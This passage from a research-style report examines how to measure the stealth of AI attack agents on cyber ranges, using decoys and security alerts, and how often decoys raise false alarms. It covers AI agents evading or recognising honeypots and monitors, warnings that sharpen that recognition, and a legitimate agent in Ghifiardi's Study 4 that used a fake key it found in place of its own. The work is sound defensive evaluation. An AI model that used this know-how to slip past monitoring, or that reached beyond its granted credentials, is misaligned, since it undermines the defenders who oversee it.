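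In both sessions with decoys, the agent read the real key and exported the records within six requests, without requesting a decoy. Both would count as untouched successes, but nothing suggests that the agent was avoiding traps. It found a working key and had no reason to look further.

In the session without decoys, the agent found the same key but kept sending its export requests to the wrong address until its three minutes ran out. If this had happened in a session with decoys, a reader could easily have credited the decoys with stopping the agent.

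Three sessions are too few for a reliable measurement. The two with decoys used the same random seed and took the same number of requests and tokens, so they're almost one observation repeated. Even two independent runs that touched no decoy would be compatible with up to 78 percent of all runs touching one.

For Study 2, Ghifiardi put the decoy where the leak had been. A model with 4 billion parameters attacked each of three versions of the service 20 times.

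| Version | Debugging page | Agent exported the records | Gateway cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | exposes the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | no longer exists | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Defended | exposes a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The sessions came in matched sets of three with the same random seed and task. All 20 pairs of baseline and defended sessions differed in the same direction. If the defences had no effect, the chance of this would be 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about two in a million. The hardened and defended sessions had the same outcome in every pair. Removing the leak therefore prevented the theft as well as replacing it with a decoy did, but the decoy also provided detection. The Wilson interval for no exports in 20 sessions goes up to 16 percent, so the study could have missed a small difference in prevention between the hardened and defended versions.

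The 19 touches don't show that the agent was careless. Its instructions named the pages to explore and the address for exporting records, and the obvious key was on the debugging page. A cautious agent would probably have taken that key too. No session found a working route to the records in the defended version, so there was also no chance to observe a stealthy success there.

Ghifiardi concludes that traps must sit on the attacker's path, which is sensible advice for a defender who wants to catch every intruder. But a decoy that every agent touches, like one that every agent misses, doesn't help an evaluator compare agents. The most informative decoys are in places where an agent has a real choice, such as among genuine secrets when only one or two of them are useful for the attack.

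Both studies used small models and a single artificial web service with one planted weakness. The model, the task and the decoy's position all changed between the studies, so the increase from no touches in two sessions to 19 in 20 sessions doesn't measure the effect of placement. A cleaner test would change only the decoy's position.

### What a warning changes

An attacker who expects decoys may behave differently from one who doesn't, and the best-controlled evidence on this comes from human attackers. In the Tularosa Study, 139 professional red-teamers each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated company network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of them.

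The network had 50 real machines. About half of the testers also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but resisted every attack. About half of each group received a warning that there might be deception on the network. (One passage in the paper assigns the warning to the groups with decoys, but the design and the results only make sense if it went to the "informed" groups.)

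| Average per tester, unless stated | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks the tester reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected attempts at one well-known Windows attack | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Minutes to first contact with a decoy | | | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Number of testers who tried to log in to a decoy | | | 22 | 11 |

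The testers who had both decoys and a warning made the least progress. They look less stealthy than the unwarned testers if any contact with a decoy counts as a touch, including a scan, because they reached their first decoy nine minutes sooner. They look stealthier if only login attempts count, because half as many of them made one.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers searched for the deception. One of them wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". That person was the only tester in the study to identify any decoys correctly, but also mistook several real machines for decoys. The warned testers may have tried fewer logins because they were getting less done, so the drop in login attempts is weak evidence that the warning helped them recognise decoys.

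Some of these differences could be due to chance. The paper leaves out comparisons that weren't statistically significant, and the difference in time to first contact has a *p*-value of 0.035, which is not strong evidence when researchers make many comparisons. The warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect.

Similarly, in an earlier pilot described in an article from USENIX, a computing association, experts who knew about the decoys became more cautious but no better at identifying them. They avoided the Windows XP machines and concentrated on Windows 7, although both groups contained real machines and decoys. Because they avoided the real XP machines too, a low touch count on the XP decoys would not have shown skill at recognizing decoys.

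hrbrmstr describes Tracebit's June benchmark, in which a warning cut full compromises from 20 to 3 percent, as a replication of the Tularosa Study with AI agents. The warned agents still tripped decoys, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos*. This resembles the human result, in which warned attackers achieved less without avoiding contact. To find out why, evaluators would have to compare how often warned and unwarned agents gave up, how many genuine assets they opened and how deeply they engaged with the decoys.

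*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) found no such drop. Its agents attacked real versions of 16 web applications and, in separate runs, imitations of them run by a language model. Four agents attacked the vulnerable real versions with and without a warning that the target might be a honeypot. With the warning, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 55 to 68.8 percent, while that of Gemini 3 Flash fell from 60 to 58.8 percent. The other two agents' rates changed by only a few points, one up and one down. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so even the rise for Sonnet could be chance.

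The conflict may arise because each Honeyval agent had one application and one specific goal, so it had little choice of target. An agent in Tracebit's cloud account could respond to a warning by leaving promising resources alone. The models, prompts and type of decoy also differed, and no published experiment separates these causes.

*Say Shibboleth* cites a 2026 study in which a prompt about honeypots raised an attack agent's rate of correct recognition from 19 to 97 percent. Touch shares from two evaluations are therefore hard to compare if only one of them told its agents about decoys. Defenders also can't assume that an attacker's agent is unwarned because, as Tracebit points out, they don't write its prompts. It makes sense to test agents with and without a warning and to publish the exact type of warning with the results.

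### Decoys that change the attack

A decoy used to measure stealth should be passive, meaning that it responds as a real asset of its kind would, records the contact and does nothing else. Tracebit, which sells decoys, has been developing some that do much more. Its results show how much a decoy can change the run it is supposed to measure.

In July 2026, Tracebit published a study of 152 runs that compared an account without decoys to the same account with the fake secret whose text is meant to make models refuse. With the secret added, the share of runs in which the agent gained administrator rights fell from 57 to 5 percent, and the share in which it completed at least one attack path fell from 91 to 15 percent.

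That may be excellent for a defender, but it makes the runs hard to score for stealth. When a touch ends the attack, evaluators can't observe later phases and usually have no critical action from which to calculate a head start. Comparisons between models also become unreliable. With the decoy in place, Kimi K2.6 completed an attack path in 22 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. This doesn't mean Kimi was stealthier, because the two models and their providers may react differently to the text. The study also can't show the effect of an ordinary decoy, because no run had a fake secret without the text.

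The October study of 773 runs has a different gap, because it never tested an account without decoys. Tracebit put ordinary decoys in every version of the account, then added nine kinds of trap, separately and together. Agents reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs with only the ordinary decoys, so those decoys didn't stop them. The decoys may still have slowed the agents down or changed their routes, which only a comparison with a decoy-free account could have shown.

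With all nine traps, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. GPT-6 Astra's average run grew from 9 to 81 minutes, and the number of objectives it completed fell from 2.4 to 1.1. An evaluator who saw only the longer runs might have concluded that Astra was being patient.

The fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys is the most awkward case for a stealth score. Four of the models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in only 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving exploitable targets alone. Their transcripts might contain sensible reasoning about avoiding traps, and their records might contain fewer touches as a result, but the supposed traps were their real targets.

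Active decoys can also be easier to recognise. In Honeyval, agents identified the imitation applications as honeypots 24 percent of the time on average. That rose to 50 percent when Vero and colleagues told the model running the application to slip instructions for AI attackers into its replies, and to 45 percent when they told it to convince attackers that the application was secure. The second instruction also lengthened the average interaction from 78.5 to 101.9 requests.

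Even passive decoys can change an attack. The decoys in the Tularosa Study only answered scans, yet 52 percent of the commands that testers aimed at a specific address included a decoy's address. Thirteen testers in the groups without decoys copied valuable files, compared with six in the groups with them, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. These decoys doubled the number of machines on the network, and a handful of fake files would probably have less effect.

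AI models may be harder to distract than people. hrbrmstr notes that in the Honeyquest questionnaire, people who spent time on a decoy tended to miss the real weakness next to it, while models went after both. That may not carry over to a range, where every decoy an agent tries uses up part of its budget.

Evaluators can reduce these effects by planting few decoys and turning off automatic responses during the scored runs. Ghifiardi's gateway, for example, could have logged the use of the fake key without cutting off the agent. A fake key that doesn't work may still make an agent suspicious, so the agent's behaviour before it first touches a decoy is the cleanest evidence.

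### Control runs

The most direct check for interference is to run the same agents on the same range without decoys and compare how often they succeed, how long they take and which routes they use. If agents succeed in 90 percent of runs without decoys and 50 percent with them, the score partly measures the decoys' effect on the attack. Detecting a smaller drop, from 90 to 80 percent, would take about 200 runs per version, by the approximation used earlier to compare two agents. Finding no difference in ten runs is therefore weak evidence that the decoys don't interfere, and comparing the number of actions or the order of the phases may reveal more.

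Running a deliberately noisy attacker tests whether an intruder could have found the decoys. The attacker can be a simple script that scans every address, opens every file it can and tries every password it finds. Unlike the script that checks the tripwires before a run, it has no list of the decoys, but it should still touch nearly all of them. If it misses one, that decoy may be out of reach, and an agent deserves no credit for avoiding it.

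Evaluators also benefit from running a quiet script that follows the shortest known route to the objective and opens nothing unnecessary. If this script touches a decoy, every successful agent on that route will too, so the touch doesn't measure how careful the agent is. The range can rank agents by stealth only if the noisy and quiet scripts get clearly different scores.

Human testers provide a familiar reference point for the agents' scores. They need the same foothold, objective, decoys and warning as the agents, or other differences will affect the comparison. It is better to compare them by phase and number of actions than by minutes, because people work much more slowly. The Tularosa Study suggests that a day may be too short to see people at their most careful, since more than half of its participants said that a typical job lasted a week or longer. Every tester in the study who faced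 decoys triggered one before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, so counting any contact would have given people and many AI agents the same touch share of 100 percent.

Evaluators can check whether decoys are plausible by also showing the attacker genuine assets, as Honeyval does. If an agent calls 60 percent of decoys fake but also 55 percent of genuine assets, it can barely tell them apart. Vero and colleagues found that Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, flagged imitation and real applications at similarly high rates, so its judgements were unreliable. Most other combinations of agent and imitation had detection rates well below 40 percent, but agents usually recognised simple imitations that followed fixed rules.

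Honeyval also tests the decoy itself by sending it ordinary requests and checking the answers against the application's specification. The language models passed between 71 and 97.5 percent of these tests. Evaluators can similarly check that a fake file or server responds correctly and fits its surroundings. Tracebit warns that AI attackers can process enough data to notice decoys that don't match the rest of an environment, for instance because nobody has accessed them for months.

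This check needs separate sessions from the scored runs, because asking an agent to look for fakes warns it that there may be some and could change the behaviour that the evaluators want to measure. People who didn't build the range should also judge the assets, since a decoy that fools one model may still look obviously wrong to someone with experience of real networks.

Decoys also lose their value once models have learned about them. Tracebit expects its research to end up in training data soon, and says more capable models are already harder to deceive. Ghifiardi and Vero and colleagues have published their code, which lets others check their work but also makes their decoys available for training. A newer model might avoid a published decoy because it remembers the example, without being any better at spotting unfamiliar ones.

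Rotating the decoys limits this problem. Evaluators can change their names, contents and positions between rounds and keep some of them private. To test for leakage, they can plant old and new decoys of the same type in equally accessible places. If a new model avoids the old ones but touches the new ones, it has probably learned the old set. All agents in a round should face the same decoys. Rerunning an older agent with the new set helps show whether a change in scores comes from the agents or from the rotation, provided the older agent's training ended before the old set became public.

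## How often decoys raise false alarms

A curious employee, a backup program or an AI agent doing its job may also touch a decoy. Companies that sell decoys tend to claim that this almost never happens. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to Honeytokens* argues that only unauthorised users would access a honeytoken, so the alarm "will not have any false positives". GitGuardian, writing in Help Net Security, claims a "near-zero" rate of false alarms, on the grounds that normal engineering work gives nobody a reason to touch its fake keys. Neither company offers a measurement. Both derive the rate from the definition of a decoy as something legitimate users are not supposed to touch.

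In this report, a false alarm is any contact with a decoy by someone or something other than an intruder. *PHANTOM* calls any interaction with a decoy an "unambiguous policy violation", which may be true if a company's policy forbids it, but an employee who breaks a policy isn't necessarily an intruder.

### False-positive rate and precision

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that sets off an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that come from real intrusions. A defender who has just received an alarm cares more about precision, which depends on both the detector and how common intrusions are (the base rate).

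*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small site that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion. If a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 legitimate records, it raises about ten false flags, and two-thirds of all its flags are real. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false flags, and only about 2 percent of all its flags are real. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore every alarm when so few were real. The figures were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies wherever intrusions are rare.

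If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of intrusions that the detector catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

For an invented example, suppose that 1 session in 10,000 on a company's network is hostile. Ten million sessions then include 1,000 hostile ones.

| Detector | Hostile sessions caught | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
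|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional detector | 90% | 1 in 100 | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Decoy that legitimate users almost never touch | 60% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 600 | 10 | 98% |
| The same decoy, which legitimate software sometimes touches | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 600 | 9,999 | 6% |

The conventional detector catches more intrusions, but an analyst would have to check about 112 of its alarms to find each real one. With the decoy, the analyst would check about one alarm for each real one in the second row, and about 18 in the third. The decoy's precision falls below 50 percent once legitimate users or software touch it in more than about 1 session in 17,000, but it stays above the conventional detector's until that rate reaches about 1 in 150.

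False-positive rates can be compared only if they use the same unit. Ben Salem (2012), in *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, built a detector that learns how a computer's owner searches for files and raises an alert when someone searches differently. It wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of two-minute periods of normal use. An eight-hour day contains 240 such periods, so each user would set off two or three false alarms a day. Using decoys to confirm the detector's alerts reduced the rate to 0.77 percent. Tracebit makes a similar point about conventional alerts, noting that a one-in-a-million error is still common across billions of events.

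### A range with only attackers on it

On many ranges, the attacking agent is the only actor. The base rate of malicious activity is then 100 percent, so any detector that fires at all has a precision of 100 percent. Evaluators can't calculate a false-positive rate, because there is no legitimate activity to flag.

In the invented ten-run table, the agent touched a decoy in six runs and conventional tools issued an alert in five. None of these warnings was a false alarm, because every run was an intrusion. A tool that raised an alert at every command would have caught all ten runs, also with no false alarms. It would look better than the decoys on this range, but it would be useless in an office because it would flag every command that employees ran.

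Even here, the harness may touch a decoy, and so may a maintenance program that came with one of the range's machines. But the main advantage that vendors claim for decoys can appear only if evaluators add ordinary users, scheduled jobs and administrators to the range, or apply the results to a real network.

Precision measured on a range depends on how much legitimate activity the evaluators choose to add, so it doesn't predict precision on a real network. Suppose they carry out ten hostile and ten legitimate runs, and six of the hostile runs and one of the legitimate ones touch a decoy. Precision on the range is 6 out of 7, or 86 percent. With the same two rates and 1 hostile session in 10,000, it would be about 0.06 percent. Evaluators should therefore publish the two rates separately, so that a defender can work out the precision for a different network.

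### Measured false alarms

The best published result for decoys comes from a working website. Han, Kheir and Balzarotti noted in *Evaluation of Deception-Based Web Attacks Detection* that people often claimed a low or zero false-positive rate for decoys in web applications, but that nobody seemed to have measured it. They added decoys to a content management system from December 2016 to June 2017, and none of the 258 users who logged in during those seven months set off a false alarm.

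The 3/*n* approximation puts the upper limit at about 1.2 percent of users over a similar period. This is good evidence that the alarms would be manageable on that site, but it isn't enough to confirm a rate as low as one in a million sessions. Confirming that rate would take about three million sessions without a false alarm, or 55 a day from each user.

Many of the decoys were also invisible in normal use, so ordinary visitors were unlikely to touch them by accident. These included extra cookies, hidden form fields and fake accounts mentioned only in a page's source code. The result may not apply to decoys that ordinary users can see, such as a fake spreadsheet in a shared folder. In a separate test, 36 percent of the successful attackers avoided the decoys.

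Ben Salem found many more false alarms with fake documents. 52 computer science students each planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 fake documents on their own computers. For about a week, a sensor recorded every time a program read, copied or compressed one. Ben Salem ignored the first hour, when the students were still naming and moving the files.

| Decoys per computer | Students | Accidental touches | Touches per student | Touches per 100 decoys |
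|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 2 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 13 | 6 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 13 | 9 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 13 | 24 | 1.85 | 4.6 |

Ben Salem concludes that false alarms increase faster than the number of decoys. The evidence is weak, because one student caused nine of the 24 touches in the last group. Without that student, the rate would be 3.1 touches per 100 decoys. Still, evaluators who plant more decoys to raise an agent's touch share should expect more false alarms.

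These students could avoid the decoys more easily than most employees could, because they had chosen the names and locations themselves. One named a file "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf" because he didn't know anyone called Sylvia. Staff who don't know where the decoys are might open more of them.

False alarms also depended on where the decoys were placed. Of the 40 most popular locations, only 15 produced any. The Downloads folder produced the most, with nine, although one student caused eight of them. The music folder came second, probably because media players open files there to look for new songs, even if the student remembers which files are fake.

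A week may also be too short to show the long-term rate. *Click This, Not That* (Barron, So and Nikiforakis, 2021) describes a 2015 study that left decoy files on volunteers' computers for two months. False alarms rose sharply just after the decoys were placed and were then rare for most of the study. People can get used to decoys, but a program that opens every file once a week will keep raising false alarms.

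In *Lost in Translation*, Voris, Boggs and Stolfo proposed helping people recognise decoys by writing them in a language that nobody at the company uses for work, with a few tempting names left in English. Their experiment measured how badly machine translation garbled the text, so it doesn't show whether the idea reduces false alarms. The foreign language wouldn't stop a backup program from opening the decoys, and it probably wouldn't deter an AI agent that can read it.

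### Software that looks at everything

Routine software can make a decoy useless by setting off false alarms, even if no employee touches the decoy. Microsoft's Defender for Identity lets a company label an account in its directory as a honeytoken, or decoy. In *Honeytoken alerts FP*, a discussion on a Microsoft forum, an administrator complained in February 2023 that the inventory program Lansweeper was setting off the alert. The program scanned the entire directory three times a day, and the administrator found no way to exempt it. The auditing program Netwrix Auditor caused the same problem. The administrator wrote that the company had to turn the alert off.

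Three false alarms a day make about 90 a month. If a real intruder touched the account once a month, only about 1 percent of the alarms would be real. Another user wrote that the same kind of alert had always been accurate during internal security tests.

Microsoft replied that a general scan of the directory shouldn't trigger the alert, and that it was splitting the alert into several types. Customers could then exclude queries about the account while still receiving alerts about attempted logins. This would separate listing a decoy from using it, since an inventory program has to list every account but doesn't need to log in to any of them.

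Other programs do more than list files. A backup program reads files to copy them, and a search tool may open them to index their contents. According to *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, decoy web links raise especially many false alarms because people click on them, and document indexers and the servers that build software fetch any link they find.

A fake key that raises an alarm only when used avoids most of these problems, since a program can copy the key without using it. But some security programs search a company's files for exposed passwords and keys, and any that test the keys they find will set off the alarm. GitGuardian describes malware called Shai-Hulud that uses a secret scanner to find and test keys in the same way, so the log of a legitimate scan could look much like the log of an attack.

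A company can set its alarm to ignore the backup program's account, but an intruder who takes over that account could then read every decoy unnoticed. It may be safer to move the decoy somewhere the program doesn't read, or to have the alarm go off only when the decoy is used, not when it is read. Both changes can also make an intruder less likely to trigger the alarm.

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) discusses this problem for honeywords, the false passwords stored beside a user's real one. An attacker who guesses a honeyword and enters it triggers an alarm that suggests the website's password file has been stolen when it hasn't. The site's operators could respond by resetting every user's password, and after enough false alarms they might ignore or disable the alarm.

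Making honeywords less like the real password makes them harder to guess, by accident or on purpose, but it also helps someone who has stolen the password file pick out the real password. The paper suggests that sites may prefer a lenient response, such as allowing the login to proceed.

### Legitimate AI agents

AI agents could become a large source of false alarms because they often explore their surroundings and try what they find. Ghifiardi observed this in Study 4, which put several attacking agents and one legitimate agent on the web service whose debugging page exposed a fake key.

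In one run, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions. It opened the debugging page anyway, used the fake key instead of its own and lost access. The gateway blocked five of the six agents in this run. Four of those five, or 80 percent, were attackers.

| Run | What controlled the agents | What the legitimate agent did |
|---|---|---|
| A | a fixed script | exported the records normally |
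| B | a model with 4 billion parameters | used the fake key and lost access |
| C | a model with 9.7 billion parameters | ran out of budget before exporting anything |
| D | a model with 9.7 billion parameters | saw the fake key but did not use it, and never exported anything |

One of the three legitimate AI agents raised a false alarm. The Wilson interval for that rate is 6 to 79 percent, so the study shows that false alarms happen but not how often. Both models were small, and a more capable one might follow its instructions more reliably. The agent in run C may also have stopped too early to be a fair test. Ghifiardi didn't test a realistic mix of legitimate traffic.

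The agent's owner might still want to hear about the false alarm in run B, because an employee who had a working password but used one from a debugging page would have to explain why. But the response should fit that kind of mistake. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a fake key as "high-signal but not conclusive" and choosing limited, easily reversed responses, like the gateway's 15-minute block.

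Tracebit has also acknowledged the problem, even though it sells decoys. Smith writes that coding agents on engineers' laptops hold real cloud credentials and "read everything they can reach, including canaries". In July 2026, Tracebit released AI Posture, a feature to deal with this. A company lists its approved coding agents, with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available at launch. The feature then labels alerts that involve AI to show whether the agent was approved, and teaches approved agents to avoid the decoys.

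Smith says that this makes accidental alarms "fall away" but gives no figures. Someone still has to investigate an unapproved agent, because it may belong to an attacker or to an engineer who installed a new tool without asking. An intruder who takes control of an approved agent might get the reassuring label, and one who finds the instructions for avoiding decoys could use them.

No one appears to have published a false-alarm rate for decoys on a company network where AI agents do ordinary work. The closest available evidence comes from Han and colleagues' study on a website and Ben Salem's study with students, both of which predate such agents.

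### Measuring the rate on a range

Evaluators can measure false alarms with runs that contain only legitimate activity. These runs need the same decoy placement and the same threshold for a touch as the hostile runs.

Real backup, indexing and scanning programs are the best choice because they will behave on a range much as they do in a company. Scripted users are less informative because they open only the files that the script's author chose, which may rule out false alarms from the start. Tests with real people can show how often curiosity leads someone to touch a decoy. AI agents can do ordinary tasks near the decoys, such as repairing a program that can't connect to its database. The runs also have to last long enough to include weekly and monthly jobs.

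Even if a test produces no false alarms, the true rate may be above zero. The next table therefore uses 3/*n* as the approximate upper confidence limit on that rate after *n* sessions without a false alarm. The last column assumes, as before, that 1 session in 10,000 is hostile and that the decoy catches 60 percent of hostile sessions.

| Legitimate sessions, none with a touch | Upper limit for the false-positive rate | Precision at that limit |
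|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 67% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 98% |

Even after a hundred clean sessions, nearly every alarm on a real network could be false. Automation makes it practical to run more sessions, but a thousand sessions with the same backup program and the same settings are closer to one observation than to a thousand. Evaluators should report how many different people, programs, AI models and machines took part, and how many of each touched a decoy. For scheduled jobs, false alarms per week are easier to interpret than the share of sessions that raise one.

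If a legitimate program touches a decoy, the evaluators may want to move it and try again. They would then have to repeat the hostile runs too, since attackers may find the decoy more or less often in its new place.

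## What decoys and security alerts each detect and miss

Most companies rely mainly on conventional security tools to detect intruders, and evaluators can score an agent by the alerts it triggers in them. This score can cover far more of the agent's activity than a few decoys can, but it depends heavily on the product, its rules and its settings.

### From an event to an alert

Endpoint tools monitor the programs and files on one computer, network tools monitor traffic between computers, and log tools collect records from many machines. All of them compare activity with rules. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), which tests language models for sorting log entries, used a free log tool called Wazuh for comparison. Wazuh read the login records of Linux machines and issued an alert whenever an entry matched one of its ready-made rules. Each rule has a number, a description and a severity level. Some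 of the alerts were for successful work by administrators, so an alert doesn't always indicate suspicious activity.

Other rules are less ambiguous. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes an AI defender that revokes a digital certificate as soon as the Windows log shows that someone obtained it through a misconfigured template. The defender's language model also receives alerts from the network tool Suricata, but only those of severity 3 or worse.

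The simplest score is the number of alerts per run, but one action can produce many alerts. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 passwords with a single command and all fail. A rule that alerts on every failed login produces 1,000 alerts, and a rule that alerts once per eight failures produces 125. A tool that groups related alerts would show the defender a single case.

Evaluators can also weight alerts by severity, but adding up the weights can give misleading scores. If agent A sets off 40 alerts at level 3 and agent B sets off one at level 12, A scores 120 and B scores 12, yet a defender might ignore all of A's alerts and respond to B's immediately. Scoring each run by its highest alert level would give B the higher score. Levels from different tools also can't simply be added together, because a higher number means a more severe alert in Wazuh and a less severe one in Suricata.

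The time to the first alert avoids both problems, and evaluators can analyse it with the same curves as the first-touch time. But ordinary activity also sets off alerts, and the earliest one may have nothing to do with the agent, so evaluators need to run the range without an attacker beforehand. The time to the first alert also differs from an average over several detections. Field Effect (2026), a security company, reports a mean time to detect of 11 minutes in a 2024 test, although it found the first sign of the attack within two minutes.

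### One attack, three alerts or hundreds

That test was part of the ATT&CK Evaluations, which show how much alert counts depend on the product. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains ATT&CK, imitates the documented methods of a real hacking group and records how each security product reports each step. In the 2025 round, 11 vendors took part, and MITRE imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda.

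According to the research firm Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, products from CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET generated only a few detections per scenario, while those from Sophos and Trend Micro generated hundreds of alerts. WatchGuard, another participant, claims its product detected the full attack with only three alerts. Forrester thinks the products with few alerts did not necessarily miss anything, because they combine related alerts into cases.

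MITRE avoids such differences by giving each small step of the attack a single rating, however many alerts it triggers. Sophos explains the ratings used for the 90 sub-steps in 2025. The best rating, "Technique", requires an alert that identifies the attacker's method. For "Tactic", the alert need only identify the attacker's aim, and for "General", it need only mark the activity as suspicious. "None" means there was no alert.

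Earlier MITRE rounds were easier to misread. In 2021, a single step could produce several detections, according to IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, so dividing detections by steps could give a rate above 100 percent. MITRE has since changed its measures several times, and results from different rounds aren't comparable.

Evaluators of AI agents could use the same step-by-step approach. If an agent completes 22 steps and 11 of them set off at least one alert, its alert rate is 50 percent, however many alerts each step produced. Comparing agents this way is less exact than MITRE's comparison because MITRE's testers follow a fixed script, while an AI agent chooses its own route. Two agents may complete different steps, some of which are much harder to detect.

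MITRE has also begun to test for false alarms. In 2024 it added harmless background activity. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* quotes William Booth, who ran the evaluations, as saying that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. MITRE (2025) rebalanced that year's detection ratings to favour informative alerts and reduce "alert fatigue". One test in that round consisted entirely of harmless activity. According to Forrester, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it, and MITRE counted each block as a false positive. MITRE dropped another test because it was too difficult to distinguish an attacker's changes from an administrator's legitimate ones.

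The results for Sophos show why one number isn't enough. The company reports that it detected all 90 sub-steps and named the technique in 86 of them. But its product also generated hundreds of alerts and blocked harmless activity. According to a footnote, the perfect result came from the "Configuration Change" run, after vendors had been able to adjust their products. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reports that vendors in the 2024 round had a day for such changes and could add new detection rules.

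IT-Administrator calls the evaluation an open-book test because MITRE names the hacking group months in advance and vendors tune their products for it. Lex Crumpton, the evaluations' technical lead, says in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors don't know which techniques MITRE will choose from the published scope. Even so, knowing the group narrows down the likely methods. A result after tuning mainly shows that the product can detect the attack once its vendor knows what to look for.

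Tuning also matters for AI evaluations, because an evaluator who adds a rule after watching agent A and then tests agent B with it makes B look noisier. The safest approach is to freeze the product version and rules before the first run and to publish them. To improve the rules later, evaluators can replay the stored logs from all the runs through the new rules.

Evaluators should turn off automatic blocking when they use security alerts, as they should with decoys. AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian testing organisation, does this in its test of endpoint products. It also separates immediate alerts from telemetry, which is recorded activity that reveals an attack only if someone investigates it. A stealth score would count only the alerts as signals, unless the evaluators specify who reads the telemetry and how often.

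Evaluators may have fewer independent product test results to choose from. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that participation in MITRE's enterprise test fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 11 in 2025. SE Labs, a British company, has started a rival test called PIVOT, with results due in January 2027. It will distinguish between products that stop an attack before serious harm and those that detect it but let the attacker continue.

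### AI attackers on monitored networks

All of these tests use human testers or scripts. AISI has tried frontier models against its own security tools, although the purpose was to find weaknesses in its systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of its research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to read data that a researcher shouldn't be able to see. For less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step chain that gave an ordinary user access to other people's data.

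A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had a sensor on each machine, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic. The agents would have looked perfectly stealthy to an evaluator who had only the basic system.

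The exercise can't be used to score the agents, because AISI doesn't name the two systems or give the number and times of the alerts. AISI also doesn't say whether the advanced system flagged any step of the successful five-step chain. The agents may have set off its alerts during failed attempts and then completed the chain without setting off any.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) reports detection times for 20 experiments. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are well-resourced hacking groups often linked to a state. The defender was another AI agent, running on either the same model or the much smaller alias2-mini. It had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attack and could use Wazuh and Velociraptor, a program for inspecting and controlling many computers remotely. The experiments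 used the same corporate and military ranges as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

The next table shows how long it took the defender to detect the attacker, in minutes from the attacker's first action.

| Group imitated | Corporate, Opus defender | Corporate, alias2-mini defender | Military, Opus defender | Military, alias2-mini defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 30 | 8 | 90 | no result |
| APT29 | 121 | 35 | 35 | 16 |
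| APT41 | 21 | never | 23 | never |
| APT44 | 49 | 120 | 10 | no result |
| Lazarus | never | never | 14 | no result |

The defender detected the attacker in 13 experiments, after a median of 30 minutes. Including the four undetected attackers, ranked last, raises the median to 35 minutes. The paper's text mentions only three undetected attackers, but its table of detection times lists four. The other three experiments had no usable detection time, for example because a console crashed.

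Scans and password guessing were the main triggers. The attackers made little use of traditional ways to hide, such as disguising their traffic, even when imitating groups known for doing so. The instructions for APT29 called for extreme stealth, while those for APT28 allowed a more aggressive approach. On the corporate range, both defenders took longer to detect the APT29 attacker, but on the military range, the Opus defender took longer to detect the APT28 attacker. Each combination was tested in only one experiment, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

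The times are also a poor measure of the attacker's stealth because the clock stops at the defender's first alert or response. One attack went undetected even though the agent imitating APT41 made more than 80,000 attempts to guess passwords. Password guessing set off Wazuh alerts in other experiments, so the defender probably overlooked the evidence. Evaluators who want to measure the attacker's stealth should record when the tool issued an alert separately from when the defender noticed it.

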